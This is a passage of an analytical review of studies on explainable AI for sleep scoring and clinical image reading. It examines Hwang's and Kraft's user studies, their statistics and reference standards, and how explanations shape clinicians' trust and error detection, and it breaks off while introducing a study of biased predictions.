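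Showing scorers a measurement would give them all the same starting point. Younes and Hanly gave scorers digital measures of sleep depth and delta duration, and marked detected spindles and K-complexes. After the scorers used this information to modify their scores, they agreed on 96.5% of epochs, up from 78.9%. Younes and Hanly counted a modified label as an error only if no scorer had assigned it in any of seven manual scoring sessions, and found such errors on about 7% of epochs. This definition suits ambiguous epochs better than a single reference label because it allows more than one defensible stage. It is also lenient, since one careless score can make a label acceptable.

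### Sweat that looks like delta waves

One technician noticed during the test that the model tended to mistake sweat artifacts for delta waves. From then on, the technician paid more attention to epochs predicted as N3 and checked whether the marked stretches were really delta waves. Hwang and colleagues report that the strategy worked, but they don't say how many errors it caught.

The delta blocks look the same whether the filter responded to brain activity or to a drifting electrode. In the raw signal, sweat usually makes the whole trace sway slowly, with the ordinary EEG still visible on top. The sway often continues for many epochs, including some when the person is clearly awake or in REM. The scorer should compare the marked channel with other electrodes, because a drift confined to one electrode is unlikely to be deep sleep.

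If the blocks follow the drift and real delta waves fill less than six seconds, the scorer should reject N3. Sweat alone is not enough reason to reject it, since people also sweat in deep sleep and the drift may cover real delta waves. If the drift hides the EEG on every channel, the scorer has to judge from the surrounding epochs or mark the label as uncertain.

This is the clearest case in the interviews of an explanation exposing an error. The technician caught it by seeing similar mistakes on several epochs and learning when to distrust the model. The blocks on just one epoch with sweat artifact would have looked like good evidence for N3.

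### Small gains over predictions alone

Hwang and colleagues compared the technicians' labels with the reference labels and with one another. The table uses their 0-to-100 scale for macro-F1 and Cohen's kappa. A technician "detected" a wrong prediction by changing it to any other stage.

| Measure | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, all technicians and epochs | 60.22 | 61.31 | .09 |
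| Macro-F1, technicians with under five years' experience | 56.75 | 60.59 | .05 |
| Macro-F1, isolated epochs | 46.55 | 50.28 | .03 |
| Kappa, all epochs | 57.02 | 59.54 | .07 |
| Kappa, isolated epochs | 51.28 | 57.21 | .002 |
| Wrong predictions detected | 28.5% | 28.5% | .39 |
| Wrong predictions changed to the correct stage | 15.68% | 16.42% | .76 |

The macro-F1 scores look low partly because one rare stage can dominate the score of a short segment. If a segment has 29 epochs of N2 and one of N1, a scorer who labels all 30 as N2 is 97% accurate. But the F1 score for N1 is zero, so the macro-F1 score, which is the average over the two stages, is 49.

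The gain was larger on isolated epochs than overall, so the technicians must have gained less than 1.09 points on the 15-minute segments. These segments are closer to ordinary scoring, where technicians can see the neighbouring epochs.

The less experienced group, which improved with explanations, included four of the nine technicians. If every technician contributed equally to the overall averages, the average for the five senior technicians fell from about 63.0 without explanations to 61.9 with them. Hwang and colleagues do not report these two figures, and a one-point difference among five people may be chance, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped experienced scorers.

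The gains were far larger compared with scoring without AI. Macro-F1 rose from 43.23 to 68.04, and kappa from 35.06 to 77.48. This comparison adds both predictions and explanations, so it can't isolate the effect of the explanations. The unaided technicians also worked under unusual conditions. Their kappa of 0.35 is about half the 0.71 that Nikkonen and colleagues found among scorers who had whole nights to work with.

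### How far the P values can be trusted

The P values match one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. Two-sided tests, which can also detect whether explanations make scoring worse, would roughly double the values, to about .05 for isolated epochs and about .10 for less experienced technicians. Hwang and colleagues also ran twelve tests and mention no correction for multiple comparisons.

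Unlike the macro-F1 tests, the kappa tests do not appear to take into account that several scores come from the same technician. Nine people form 36 pairs, and each person belongs to eight of them, so one person's unusual scoring can affect all eight. The P value of .002 for agreement on isolated epochs therefore makes the result look more certain than it is.

The article's statistics are also inconsistent. The results section gives P values of .09 for the overall gain in macro-F1 and .05 for the gain among less experienced technicians, but the discussion gives about .17 and .02. The results section also lists 26 observations and a test statistic of 1.63 for both comparisons, although the first included nine technicians and the second only four. A statistic of 1.63 corresponds to a one-sided P value of .05, so the entry for all technicians must contain a mistake.

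Hwang and colleagues reported a larger overall gain, from 60.20 to 62.71, in the abstract they submitted in March 2021. They must have changed the analysis before publication, and the values in the discussion may be left over from an earlier version. The gain for less experienced technicians is the main quantitative claim in the published abstract, and the evidence for it is weak.

### Wrong predictions stayed wrong

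The model mislabelled 121 of the 392 test epochs (31%). The technicians changed 28.5% of these wrong labels both with and without explanations, and explanations did not make them significantly better at choosing the correct stage. Less experienced technicians changed 30.52% of the wrong labels with explanations and 27.19% without, but this difference was not significant.

Hwang and colleagues give the detection rate as "28.5% (112/392)", but the fraction cannot be right. The denominator should be the 121 wrong predictions, and 112 of 121 would be 93%. For the technicians to average 93% when the four less experienced ones detected about 30%, the other five would have had to average more than 140%. Most likely, 28.5% is the true rate and someone calculated the count from the wrong total. In that case, an average technician changed about 34 of the 121 wrong labels.

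The rate of correct revision, 16.42%, is also unclear. Hwang and colleagues describe it as a share of the wrong predictions that technicians detected, which would mean that technicians corrected fewer than 5% of the model's errors. If it is instead a share of all 121 errors, they corrected about 20, so most of the errors remained either way.

The results for the four less experienced technicians are unclear. Their average rate of correct revision rose from 12.90% to 16.67% with explanations, but the test statistic is negative and the effect size is −1.0. On the usual reading, that effect size means every technician in the group did worse with explanations, so the average could not have risen. Either the averages or the sign must be reversed. The results therefore don't rule out a small benefit or a small harm for this group.

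Hwang and colleagues expected wrong predictions to have explanations that looked wrong. This probably did not help because the marks can point to real waves even when the label is wrong. For example, when the model labels an N3 epoch N2, the scorer may confirm the boxed spindle in the EEG and find nothing wrong with the explanation, while the delta blocks that could reveal the error stay hidden.

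### Why agreement can rise without better error detection

The kappa between two scorers does not use the reference label. Scorers who all start from the same prediction will agree more if they change it less often. Suppose the model is right on 70 of 100 epochs, and two scorers correct the same nine of its 30 errors. Each scorer also changes some correct predictions by mistake, but on different epochs, so they disagree on those epochs.

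| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each scorer corrects | 9 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Correct predictions each scorer spoils | 10 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Epochs on which the scorers agree | 80 | 92 |
| Epochs each scorer labels correctly | 69 | 75 |

If scorers leave more correct predictions alone, agreement and accuracy both rise, even if they find no more of the model's errors. That would be a real benefit, and it could explain the higher scores on isolated epochs in Hwang and colleagues' study. But they do not report how often technicians changed correct predictions, so we can't tell whether this happened.

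The missing number also matters because review may have made the labels less accurate. The model labelled 271 epochs correctly. If an average technician corrected 20 of its errors but changed more than 20 of its correct labels (about 7%) to wrong ones, the reviewed labels were less accurate than the model's own.

Agreement can also rise because scorers accept the same errors. If two scorers would each have corrected a different error without explanations, but the marks persuaded both to keep the model's labels, they would agree more and be less accurate. One technician said in the first round of interviews, "I need grounds that convince me." Convincing grounds can lead scorers to agree on the right label or the wrong one, depending on whether the model is right.

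Predictions can have this effect without any explanation. In *Computer-assisted analysis of polysomnographic recordings improves inter-scorer associated agreement and scoring times* (Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman, 2022), twelve technicians from one sleep centre staged five nights by hand. At least four months later, they reviewed automatic staging of the same nights. The median kappa between pairs of technicians rose from 0.76 to 0.80, and the median time per night fell from 32.6 to 24.5 minutes. With roughly 900 epochs a night, reviewing took less than two seconds per epoch.

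Alvarez-Estevez and Rijsman interpret the higher agreement as better consistency and therefore a better diagnosis. They did not measure how many of the system's errors the technicians found, and at that speed some of the agreement could come from technicians accepting the same automatic labels. They also describe an earlier system in which kappa rose from 0.76 to 0.99. Two experts reviewed its output with software that limited how many epochs they had to look at. They changed only 4% on average, and two people who start with identical labels and change so few can easily reach near-perfect agreement.

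Human scorers can also agree on a label and later change it. Younes and colleagues had scorers stage the same recordings more than once. In an average recording, 92 epochs had labels that the scorers agreed on in the first session but that changed in a second manual session or when they edited automatic scores.

### Ambiguous predictions

Hwang and colleagues conclude that their explanations made the predictions convincing but did not reveal which ones were ambiguous. It is unclear from their data how much of the problem was due to ambiguity, because the 121 errors probably include both plain mistakes and defensible choices. Every 15-minute segment contained a change of stage, where disagreement is common.

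A good explanation should lead the scorer to change the label when the model has made a plain mistake, and to look again when the epoch is ambiguous, even if the label stays the same. The measures in this study record only the final label, so a technician who hesitated for a minute counts the same as one who accepted the label at a glance. Scoring times would have helped to distinguish the two, but Hwang and colleagues left those to future work. They also suggest that the software could show how uncertain the model is about each prediction.

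## Showing explanations from the start or in a second pass

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, showed eight professional sleep scorers a model's confidence and saliency marks. The scorers saw this information either from the start or only after scoring the recording by hand. The researchers report in their abstract that explained suggestions beat unexplained ones by about 30% in the second pass. But each condition used a different patient's recording, and about half of the 30% comes from how well the AI did on those recordings.

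### Marking arousals

The scorers in this study marked arousals rather than staging epochs. Arousals are brief interruptions of sleep that physicians count per hour to judge how fragmented a night was. *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers* (Pitkänen, Huttunen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the AASM rules, which define an arousal as an abrupt shift in EEG frequency that lasts at least three seconds and follows at least ten seconds of sleep. In REM sleep, chin muscle tone must also rise. *State-of-the-art sleep arousal detection evaluated on a comprehensive clinical dataset* (Ehrlich, Sehr and colleagues, 2024) notes that an arousal may be spontaneous or may follow a pause in breathing or a leg movement. Those events can explain an arousal, but the scorer still has to find it in the EEG.

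Clinicians usually mark only where an arousal starts, and Kraft's team had built an evaluation method, *ALPEC* (2025), around this habit. Marks in the user study were also single points in time.

Scorers agree less on arousals than on sleep stages. Nikkonen and colleagues found a kappa of 0.71 for staging on 50 recordings. Pitkänen and colleagues compared experts' arousal scoring on the same recordings second by second and found a median kappa of 0.46. In *Feasibility and acceptance of self-applied home type-II PSG studies* (2025), two certified scorers' hourly arousal counts had an intraclass correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.97 for breathing events. Joint training may improve agreement on arousals, as it does on staging, since the three scorers in Choi and colleagues' study, who worked at one hospital, reached a kappa of 0.87 on arousals.

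### The explanation package

The AI gives each moment of the recording a confidence score for the start of an arousal, and the software suggests an arousal wherever the smoothed score exceeds 0.11. Kraft and colleagues set the threshold this low so that the AI would miss few arousals. They chose the value that gave the highest F2 score on the training recordings:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

Here $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, which is weighted more heavily than in the F1 score. The scorers therefore had to reject many false suggestions.

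Participants saw only the suggestions in the unexplained conditions. The explained conditions added the elements in the table, which participants later rated for helpfulness.

| Element | What it showed | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency marks | Dots on the ten most relevant channels, within 60 seconds centred on the suggested start | 8.4 |
| Channel ranking | A bar chart of the 20 channels that contributed most across many arousals | 7.1 |
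| Confidence curve | The model's score at every moment, with the decision threshold drawn in | 8.5 |
| Most likely start | A dashed line inside the suggested interval | 6.9 |
| Confidence bar | The highest score for the selected suggestion | 6.5 |

DeepLIFT produced the marks by dividing the difference between the model's output and a baseline output among the model's inputs. Scorers could choose one of three levels of detail, each with its own threshold for displaying a mark. Six of the eight scorers preferred the middle level, and two preferred the most detailed. At every level, the software showed only positive contributions, so scorers could not see which parts of the signal counted against an arousal.

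Kraft and colleagues used random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 as the baseline. They acknowledge that this could distort the marks on some channels, because the channels in a sleep recording differ so much. They add that any unfaithful marks would let them see whether scorers noticed, but they could not measure this because they did not establish which marks were unfaithful.

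Their only check on the marks was a comparison with GradientSHAP, a related method, on one randomly chosen arousal. The two methods ranked the channels almost identically (rank correlation 0.93), but on most channels they agreed only weakly on which moments mattered. Both used the same noise baseline, so even their agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. The paper reports no deletion or randomisation test.

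### The same marks against two references

The eight scorers all had at least four years of experience. Each worked on four recordings, from the beginning of the night until 1 a.m., or about three hours of sleep per patient. On two recordings, the scorer marked arousals by hand and then reviewed the recording with the AI's suggestions. On the other two, the suggestions were on screen from the start. In each pair, the suggestions were explained on one recording and unexplained on the other.

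The manual passes let Kraft and colleagues compare each scorer's marks before and after the review. They judged the marks against two references. The first was the clinical scoring from the hospital in Esslingen, Germany, that supplied the recordings. About five experts had done this scoring during routine work, one expert per recording, and the AI was trained on other recordings from the same collection. The second reference was a consensus of the eight participants' manual marks and the clinical marks.

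| Two second-pass recordings combined | Clinical reference | Scorers' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Arousals in the reference | 160 | 76 |
| F1, scorers alone | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| F1, scorers with AI | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| F1, AI alone | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Recall, scorers alone and with AI | 0.36 and 0.55 | 0.69 and 0.84 |
| Precision, scorers alone and with AI | 0.56 and 0.60 | 0.51 and 0.44 |

The AI improved every scorer's F1 against the clinical reference, but the AI alone did better than any scorer working with it. Taken at face value, this means the scorers should have accepted every suggestion. Against the consensus, the AI helped them find more arousals but also led them to add so many false ones that their average F1 did not change.

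Both columns use the same marks. On average, a scorer had 107 marks after the manual pass and 154 after the review, an increase of 47. The number of correct marks rose by about 30 when judged against the clinical reference and by about 13 when judged against the consensus.

The choice of reference can reverse the result for a single participant. Scorer 1, who had the best unaided F1 against the consensus, went from 102 marks to 133. Measured against the clinical reference, that was 22 more correct marks and 9 more false ones, and the F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59. Measured against the consensus, it was 2 more correct marks and 29 more false ones, and the F1 fell from 0.70 to 0.61.

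### How the consensus came to have half as many arousals

To build the consensus, Kraft and colleagues first grouped marks that were close together in time, with gaps of up to about 9.7 seconds. They dropped any mark that no second person had made nearby. An algorithm then estimated how reliable each scorer was and, from that, how likely each group was to be a real arousal. In one update, the odds for group $j$ become:

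$$\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \frac{P_j^{\text{prev}}}{1-P_j^{\text{prev}}}\;\prod_{k\ \text{marked}}\frac{s_k}{1-p_k}\;\prod_{k\ \text{did not}}\frac{1-s_k}{p_k}$$

The sensitivity $s_k$ is the share of real arousals that scorer $k$ marks, and the specificity $p_k$ is the share of the other groups that scorer $k$ leaves unmarked. The algorithm re-estimates both from the new probabilities and repeats until the values converge. Groups with a final probability of at least 0.5 enter the consensus.

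The result is close to a weighted vote. Suppose all nine people have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, and the starting probability is 0.5. One update gives a group a probability of 0.53 if four of them marked it, but only 0.11 if three did. An arousal that the clinical scorer and two participants marked would count as correct against one reference and false against the other.

Such cases were common because the scorers barely agreed, with a mean pairwise kappa of 0.12. This isn't directly comparable with Pitkänen and colleagues' 0.46, because Kraft and colleagues calculated kappa only over the groups, where at least two people had marked something. They left out the long stretches where everyone agreed that nothing happened. But the disagreement was still large, with participants' unaided totals ranging from 48 to 212 marks.

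The clinical reference favours the AI, which learned from scorers at the same hospital, while the consensus favours unaided scoring, because each participant's manual marks counted towards it and the marks they added later did not. Kraft and colleagues call the consensus more suitable for claims of objective correctness, but they base their main statistical tests on the clinical reference. The clinical marks have an F1 of 0.56 against the consensus, about the same as an average participant's. The clinical scorer therefore looks like one more expert with a particular style, and the AI moved the participants towards that style.

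This may be useful to a hospital that wants its scorers to be consistent, since the standard deviation of the participants' F1 scores against the clinical reference fell from 0.09 to 0.05. But how disturbed a patient's sleep appears could depend on whether scorers are aligned with the clinical reference or the consensus. Over roughly six hours of recording, the clinical reference has about 27 arousals per hour and the consensus about 13.

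A study can report several verdicts instead of relying on one. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI treatment recommendations, compared clinicians' decisions with the AI's recommendation, what the patient's own clinician had done, and the majority choice of senior physicians who worked without AI. Readers can then see which of these the AI's users moved towards or away from.

### Where the 30% comes from

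Kraft and colleagues compared explained with unexplained suggestions using a relative F1, the score of the scorers with AI divided by the score of the AI alone:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{F1_{\text{scorers with AI}}}{F1_{\text{AI}}}$$

They wanted to correct for differences in difficulty between recordings. They had chosen recordings on which the AI performed similarly over the full night, but they used only the part before 1 a.m., where its performance differed between them. All the scores below use the clinical reference.

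| Condition | AI alone, full night | AI alone, part used | Scorers with AI | Relative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pass, explained | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Second pass, unexplained | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| From the start, explained | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| From the start, unexplained | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

In the second pass, the relative F1 is 30% higher with explanations. It splits into two nearly equal factors:

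$$\frac{0.90}{0.69} \approx \frac{0.59}{0.52}\times\frac{0.75}{0.66} \approx 1.13 \times 1.14$$

The difference in relative F1 reflects both the scorers' own results and the AI's, and the AI did worse on the recording with explanations. When help was given from the start, the scorers did worse with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58), yet their relative F1 was 8% higher with explanations. Kraft and colleagues also report an 18% benefit from explanations across both timings, but the average raw scores differ by only about 3%.

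Dividing by the AI's score assumes that a recording that is harder for the AI is harder for people in the same proportion, and the manual passes give some evidence against that. Kraft and colleagues also scored how close each person's total came to the clinical total, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Unaided, the participants averaged 0.72 on the recording that later had explanations and 0.73 on the other, so the two seem to have been about equally hard for people, at least for counting. If so, the raw difference between 0.59 and 0.52 is a better estimate of the benefit, though it still compares two different patients.

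The relative F1 is also higher when scorers agree with the AI. A scorer who accepts every suggestion and adds nothing gets 1, which is higher than the average in any condition. Kraft and colleagues warn that a high value may reflect trust or compliance without greater accuracy.

The 30% difference was statistically significant (corrected P = .047). But the test treats the eight scorers as the sample, and all eight saw the same recording in each condition. The result suggests that other scorers would show the same difference on these two recordings. It can't show whether the difference would hold for other recordings, because there was only one per condition. Kraft and colleagues varied the order of the conditions between scorers but not which recording was paired with which condition. If they had rotated the pairing, each recording could have appeared in each of the four conditions for two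 scorers.

Even a well-controlled difference would not isolate the effect of saliency, since the explained conditions added the saliency marks together with the confidence curve and threshold. Scorers rated the confidence curve slightly higher than the DeepLIFT marks. When asked how the explanations had helped them validate suggestions, one scorer answered only "Confidence", and another said they had missed the threshold and the confidence values when working without explanations. Separating the effects of saliency and confidence would require a condition with the confidence curve but no saliency marks. Kraft (2026) nevertheless presents the results as showing advantages of transparent explanations over black-box AI in *Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, a dissertation that includes this study.

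### Second pass or from the start

The main evidence for a second pass is the total number of arousals scorers counted. Scorers who had unexplained suggestions from the start counted 43% fewer than the clinical reference, while those who reviewed their own scoring with explained suggestions counted 14% fewer. On average, the second pass reduced undercounting by 24 percentage points, a significant effect.

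The recordings differed here too, and a simpler reason for the higher counts is that scorers added many marks in the second pass and deleted hardly any. Half of them deleted none with explanations, and only one deleted any without them. A scorer who starts below the clinical total and almost only adds marks will move closer to it whether or not the additions are right. Judged by the consensus, the same scorers were already marking too many. Their average of 107 marks was about 40% above the consensus total of 76, and after the review it was twice the consensus total.

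Kraft and colleagues cannot repeat the timing comparison with a consensus, because the participants never scored the other two recordings without the AI. The comparison within the second pass has fewer confounds because it covers the same people on the same recording. On a scale where 1 means a match with the clinical total, their average rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with explained suggestions and from 0.73 to 0.78 with unexplained ones, but neither gain was significant.

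In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in the same 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the AI's output immediately, and the other had to enter provisional answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, rarely revised their answers, and found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the group that saw its output immediately became only slightly more accurate because they also followed its mistakes.

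Answering first therefore made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was good or bad. Clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* also tended to keep their first assessment and criticise the AI's. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested decision support for time-critical medical events, several participants said that when a recommendation contradicted their initial decision, it made them reflect on that decision.

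Kraft's scorers made far more changes in their second pass than the radiologists did, possibly because adding a missed arousal doesn't require a scorer to take back a decision. Staging is more like the X-ray task, because every epoch already has a label and changing it means admitting that the first choice was wrong. A second pass might therefore have less effect on staging than on arousals.

It also takes time. These are the median times for about three hours of recording, and the second-pass conditions include the manual scoring.

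| | Unexplained | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 18 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Second pass | 38 minutes | 66 minutes |

At the slowest of these rates, scoring arousals alone in an eight-hour recording would take almost three hours. Regular users would probably be faster, since the participants were new to the tool and the protocol required them to engage with the explanations. Some became quicker after the first few. Kraft and colleagues expect the second pass to speed up less, because the scorer has to go through the recording again.

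Fogliato and colleagues found no increase in time when radiologists answered before seeing the AI's output. They revealed the output after each image, so the radiologist could compare it with an answer that was still fresh. A sleep-scoring tool could likewise reveal its suggestions after each screen of signal instead of at the end of the recording. The scorer would still judge each screen independently first, but would not have to find every disputed place again.

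Six of Kraft's eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start. One thought this was easier for experienced scorers but "somewhat tempting for newcomers". Kraft and colleagues recommend assistance from the start for routine work and a second pass for audits, teaching and complex cases. Their accuracy results only weakly support this division, but a first pass by hand also records what the scorer thought before seeing the AI. Without this record, a clinic can't tell how much the AI is changing its scoring.

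### Trust and uncertain arousals

The scorers' trust in the AI averaged 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without. Their confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4, so on average they trusted the AI with explanations slightly more than themselves. They also rated suggestions as easier to validate with explanations (8.8) than without (7.8). One scorer said explanations made scoring much faster because the AI could be relied on to have marked everything important. This scorer was 1.5 times as fast with explanations when they were shown from the start, but took about twice as long with them in the second pass.

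Several scorers commented on arousals they were unsure about. One wrote that explanations helped in uncertain cases and were often conclusive. Another said an explanation had partly convinced them to mark an arousal, and a third said one had made them look more closely. A fourth worked more independently and decided whether the AI was right after wondering why it had marked something or, when there was an explanation, looking at why.

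A scorer can use an explanation to settle a doubtful case or as a prompt to look more closely. A closer look can lead the scorer to keep or reject the AI's suggestion, while an explanation taken as conclusive ends the check. If experts would disagree about an arousal, an explanation of why the AI suggested it gives only one side, particularly when the software hides negative contributions. Scorers could rate their confidence in each arousal on a five-point scale, so the study could have measured which use was more common. But Kraft and colleagues do not report whether explanations changed the marks that scorers felt unsure about.

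One participant, scorer 5, relied on the AI much more than the others. This scorer marked 212 arousals by hand on the two second-pass recordings, more than anyone else, and the review raised the total to 311. Recall against the consensus rose to 0.99, and precision fell to 0.24. In the last condition, which showed unexplained suggestions from the start, scorer 5 accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes, but looked only at the places the AI had marked and so could not find any arousal it had missed.

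Scorer 5 thought that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, but on the second-pass recordings, 62% of its suggestions matched the clinical reference and 35% matched the consensus. Kraft and colleagues call this misplaced trust. Scorer 5's total in that condition was still the closest to the clinical reference, because the AI happened to do well on that recording, so an evaluation based only on totals would have ranked the least careful check as the best.

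### Breathing and pulse as reasons for an arousal

The channel ranking put abdominal breathing movements first, pulse second and chest breathing movements third. None of these can establish an arousal under the AASM rules. Kraft and colleagues showed this ranking to all the scorers, who nevertheless rated the explanations' plausibility at 8.5 out of 10 and all called them completely understandable.

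At least two scorers noticed the mismatch. One wrote that the AI's data differed greatly from what a scorer normally looks at. Another wanted the AI to focus more on increases in EEG frequency and only then on other signals. When asked what patterns the AI seemed to use, scorers named pulse, breathing, leg movements, muscle tone and EEG, so several had understood that it relied on more than the EEG. But most didn't describe this as a fault. One said the other channels made decisions plausible and simplified the choice.

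The high ratings make sense if scorers judged the marks by whether they fit a familiar clinical sequence, such as a pause in breathing, a faster pulse and then an arousal. Marks on the first two make the third easy to believe. One scorer recalled a case where the AI was right because of a leg movement that the scorer had overlooked. Another pointed out that leg movements do not always lead to an arousal. To check a suggested arousal, the scorer has to look for the three-second shift in the EEG and the ten seconds of sleep before it. Without that shift, even clear marks on the breathing channels are no reason to accept the suggestion.

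The display made this check harder than necessary because it showed only the ten channels with the highest relevance, which might not include an EEG channel. Kraft and colleagues propose keeping one EEG channel prominently visible in every explanation. Scorers also found suggested arousals in stretches where they judged the patient to be awake. The rules exclude these arousals, and software could filter them out.

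The ranking may also help explain the gap between the two references. If the hospital's scorers tended to mark an arousal after a breathing event even when the EEG change was slight, the AI would have learned to treat breathing as strong evidence. Participants who required a clear EEG shift would then have marked fewer arousals. This is a guess, because Kraft and colleagues did not check how many of the disputed arousals met the three-second rule. The pulse ranking is also uncertain, because DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP agreed least about timing on the pulse channel.

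A team can reduce the mismatch by giving the model fewer signals. Pitkänen and colleagues trained theirs on one EEG channel, chin EMG and nasal airflow pressure. On recordings from a different study, its median F1 against ten individual scorers was 0.61, compared with 0.57 among the scorers themselves. Saliency marks for such a model could still fall more on airflow than on EEG, but a scorer would have only three signals to compare.

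## When the prediction is wrong: errors, persuasion and experience

The two sleep studies of explanations had only eight or nine participants each, too few to settle whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions. Researchers in other specialties, especially radiology, have run larger experiments, but many report only whether clinicians became more accurate overall. An explanation can improve overall accuracy without helping anyone spot an error, because it may persuade clinicians to accept more of the AI's suggestions.

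When a clinician either accepts or rejects a suggestion, the change in accuracy is:

$$\Delta = p\,a_R - (1-p)\,a_W$$

Here $p$ is the share of suggestions that are right, $a_R$ is the rise in acceptance of right suggestions when clinicians see an explanation, and $a_W$ is the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of cases and the explanation makes clinicians 5 percentage points more likely to accept any suggestion. Their accuracy rises by $3.5 - 1.5 = 2$ points, although they are no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. A study has to measure $a_W$ separately to find out whether an explanation helps clinicians notice errors.

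### Studies with only correct advice

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays with little formal training. For half of the cases, the advice included arrows pointing to the area behind the diagnosis. Some participants believed the advice came from an AI and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist, but a senior radiologist had prepared all of it, including the arrows.

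All the advice was correct, so Gaube and colleagues counted an answer as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the proposed diagnosis. A physician who agreed with every diagnosis without opening an image would have scored 100%. In the formula, $p$ was 1 and the study measured only $a_R$.

The arrows raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points among the non-radiologists (P = .042) and by 3.41 points among the radiologists (P = .120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that non-specialists benefit most, but a significant result in only one group does not show that the groups differ, and their regression had no term for such a difference. The P values imply a standard error of about 3.5 points for the 2.25-point gap between the groups, so the arrows may have helped both groups equally.

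The radiologists also had less room to improve. They were right 94.6% of the time with arrows and advice labelled as coming from an AI. The arrows appeared to help them much more on the hardest X-ray than on the others.

Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because a few errors among eight cases might have led participants to dismiss the adviser altogether. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot with the same restriction and lists it as a limitation. Such experiments can show that explanations help clinicians accept good advice, but they cannot measure over-reliance.

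### What the explanation adds to the prediction

An experiment also needs a condition in which clinicians see the AI's prediction without an explanation. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) included one. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They worked unaided, with the AI's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap.

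*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of an image. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays using AI predictions either with or without explanations.

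The retinopathy figures below come from a summary in Ophthalmology 360. They cover disease that was at least moderate.

| Readers | Measure | Unaided | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | Sensitivity | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Neurosurgeons | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Radiologists | Balanced accuracy | Not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% |

The prediction accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the first two studies. The explanation added about one point, similar to what it added to the sleep technicians' macro-F1 in Hwang and colleagues' study. The neurosurgeons' extra gain was not significant, and some of it could have come from practice because they always saw the map last.

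The heatmap improved the ophthalmologists' accuracy on eyes with retinopathy but reduced it on eyes without. One possible reason is that a heatmap highlights something even in a healthy retina, which may make a harmless spot look like a lesion.

The lung-lesion study found a much larger benefit from explanations. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 4.7 points higher with them (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Radiologists with and without explanations detected the same share of diseased cases, 90.4%. If this detection rate is the same as sensitivity, specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, must have risen from about 67.8% to 77.2%, so the radiologists with explanations raised fewer false alarms. They may have checked the areas the saliency map highlighted and found nothing there, which is how a saliency map is supposed to help. The averages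 do not show how many of the avoided false alarms began as wrong suggestions from the AI.

Some studies report much larger gains because they compare using the whole AI tool with having no help. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), eight medical professionals who were not EEG experts classified 100 EEG samples from intensive care into six categories, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI displayed a probability for each category and a prototype, which was an earlier EEG sample that its model rated as similar.

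In the study by Barnett and colleagues, average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with AI, and all eight readers improved, by between 11 and 39 points. The prototype's contribution is unknown because no condition showed the probabilities alone. The study does not separate results for samples the model classified correctly from results for those it got wrong. It used samples on which experts agreed closely, so it provides little evidence about the ambiguous patterns between categories. Practice may have contributed to the improvement. The five readers who worked without AI first gained 27 points on average, compared with 20 for the three who had AI first, though groups this small can differ by chance.

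Like Sleep-CAM's map, the comparison with prototypes is part of how Barnett and colleagues' model makes its prediction. But the comparison doesn't show the clinician which features made two EEGs similar, such as their amplitude or the spacing of the waves. The model can also match an EEG to the wrong example and make a wrong prediction, even when the comparison faithfully shows the match it used.

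### Biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. According to The Hospitalist, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The AI's predictions came with image explanations for 226 clinicians and without them for 231.

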